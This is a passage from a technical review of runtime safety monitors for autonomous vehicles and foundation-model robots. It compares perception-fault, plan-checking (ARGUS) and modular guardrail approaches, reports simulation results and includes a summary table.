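Because the measure is relative, it excludes danger that perception has reported correctly. Suppose perception detects a car cutting in but underestimates the speed of a distant cyclist. The situation is risky, but the error adds almost nothing to the risk, so this monitor raises no alarm and the planner handles the response.

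Antonante and colleagues tested the method in 100 simulated scenarios with faults such as missed obstacles, falsely detected obstacles and wrong speeds. The method's best setting flagged 22 of the 24 scenarios that ended in a collision, with an average warning time of 4.7 seconds and a median of 3.0. It also flagged 5 of the 76 without a collision. A monitor that compared plain collision probabilities in the same scenarios flagged as many collisions, but 28% of its alarms were correct, compared with 81% for the method's best setting.

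The monitor performed best at p = 0.99, but the published bound is uninformative at that setting. With 1,000 samples per scene, the allowance for sampling error is 0.039, so θ would have to cover more than 100% of the forecasts. The good result at p = 0.99 is therefore purely empirical. At p = 0.95, where the bound is informative, the monitor caught 96% of collisions and 68% of its alarms were justified.

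A larger limitation is that the researchers did not build the first two steps. They assumed a working fault detector and made the plausible scenes by adding small random errors, such as 0.2 metres in position, to the true scene. The risk estimator therefore received scenes that were nearly correct. A real generator would need at least one sensor that had perceived the object correctly.

#### How often better perception helps

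Cong and Luong measured the link between perception and decisions directly. If L is the loss from a decision, the value of using the high-resolution detector on an image is

V = L(decision from low resolution) − L(decision from high resolution)

A negative V means that the result that took more computation made the decision worse. In one street scene, the high-resolution detector found a bus that the other detector had missed. Software then placed the bus in the car's path when it was to one side, so the car would have braked hard for no reason.

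With one braking controller, only 273 of 3,376 images had a nonzero V. Where an image changed both the perception score and the decision, the two changes had opposite signs in 25% to 51% of cases. A monitor that ranked perception errors by size would often choose the wrong ones. However, these figures concern single decisions in a fixed scene, so they don't show which errors the next few images would have corrected.

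#### Checking the plan itself

A monitor can also check the planned path for hazards instead of looking for faults in individual components. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) attached such a monitor to three end-to-end driving networks. The monitor forecasts the motion of the car and its surroundings over the next three seconds and checks for collisions, missed stop signals and stalling. If hazards persist, a rule-based driver takes over until the network's plans have been safe for a set number of frames.

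The table shows the share of 220 simulated routes that each network completed in time and without a violation. In the last column, the monitor and the rule-based driver received exact data from the simulator.

| Network | Alone | With ARGUS | With ARGUS and exact data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.6% | 32.7% | 38.6% |
| UniAD | 14.1% | 39.6% | 52.3% |
| VAD | 17.3% | 39.1% | 44.6% |

This is good closed-loop evidence that checking plans can prevent failures, although the result depends on both the monitor and the rule-based driver. The difference between the last two columns shows how much worse the results are with imperfect perception. Wang and colleagues also give a formal safety guarantee, but it assumes accurate perception and dynamics, which component monitors are designed to check.

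Engineers can use knowledge of past failures without training a new predictor. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) sorts a system's recorded failures into groups and gives descriptions of the groups to a language-model monitor. On 200 ordinary driving videos and 200 from a separate crash collection, the descriptions improved the monitor's balance between missed failures and false alarms. On 326 indoor robot runs, the monitor performed as well as a classifier made for that environment.

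### The proposal for modular guardrails

In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that no single safety mechanism is enough for robots controlled by large general-purpose models. A collision filter cannot detect that handing someone a knife blade first is dangerous, and a language model that could detect this is too slow to prevent a collision. They also argue that a single learned guardrail would be fragile, because catastrophic failures are rare in its training data and safety requirements change after deployment.

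One proposed design separates the guardrail from the model it checks, so the two share no parameters or training objectives. Separate modules inside the guardrail monitor perception, plans and commands. A decision gate can reject a plan, and an action gate can change a command before it reaches the motors. Engineers can test and update each module independently.

In one of their examples, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child enters the room. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot freeze with the pan in its hand. In their design, the monitor responds to the hazard by enlarging the keep-out zone from 0.3 metres to 1 metre, and the action gate steers the robot around it.

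The example makes the design plausible, but Kim and colleagues report no experiment, and their examples do not justify the word "necessary" in their title. They show that some mechanisms miss some hazards when used alone, but not that every mechanism must, or that a modular guardrail would catch those hazards. They acknowledge that independence is hard to achieve when the guardrail itself uses large models, since these may share training data with the robot's model, and that such models can respond too slowly.

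The proposal also leaves open the choice between component and end-to-end monitoring. The guardrail could include both, with a predictor of whole-system failure as one module beside monitors for perception and control. ARGUS provides limited support for keeping the guardrail separate, because the same design improved the performance of three different networks without modifying them.

### The approaches side by side

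The middle column of the table covers designs that weigh a perception fault by its effect on the plan.

| | Component-level | Fault weighed by its effect | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needs | Normal data for each component; labelled errors help | A working fault detector, a traffic forecaster and plausible corrected scenes | Examples of system-level failure, or an accurate forecaster and a written requirement |
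| Lead time | Potentially long, because a fault can be detectable before any danger; short or none for slow drifts | 4.7 seconds on average in simulation | Usually limited by the forecast, such as 3 seconds for Sharifi and colleagues |
| False alarms | Often many, because most errors are harmless; they rise as engineers add monitors, reaching 31% of all images for Dario and colleagues | 5 of 76 harmless scenarios, with nearly correct scenes supplied | Few in familiar conditions; many when engineers demand high recall or conditions change |
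| Diagnosis | Indicates a component, unless several faults share a pattern | Requires a diagnosis before it can start | Little or none |
| Upkeep | Recalibrate the changed component's monitor and check the others | Update the fault detector and forecaster when sensors or traffic change | Renew labels or forecasts after any change that affects the vehicle's behaviour |
| Type of guarantee | A limit on false alarms or estimation error, for data that meet the calibration assumptions | A lower bound on added risk, if the plausible scenes include the real one | A limit on missed failures or forecast errors, for conditions like those in calibration |
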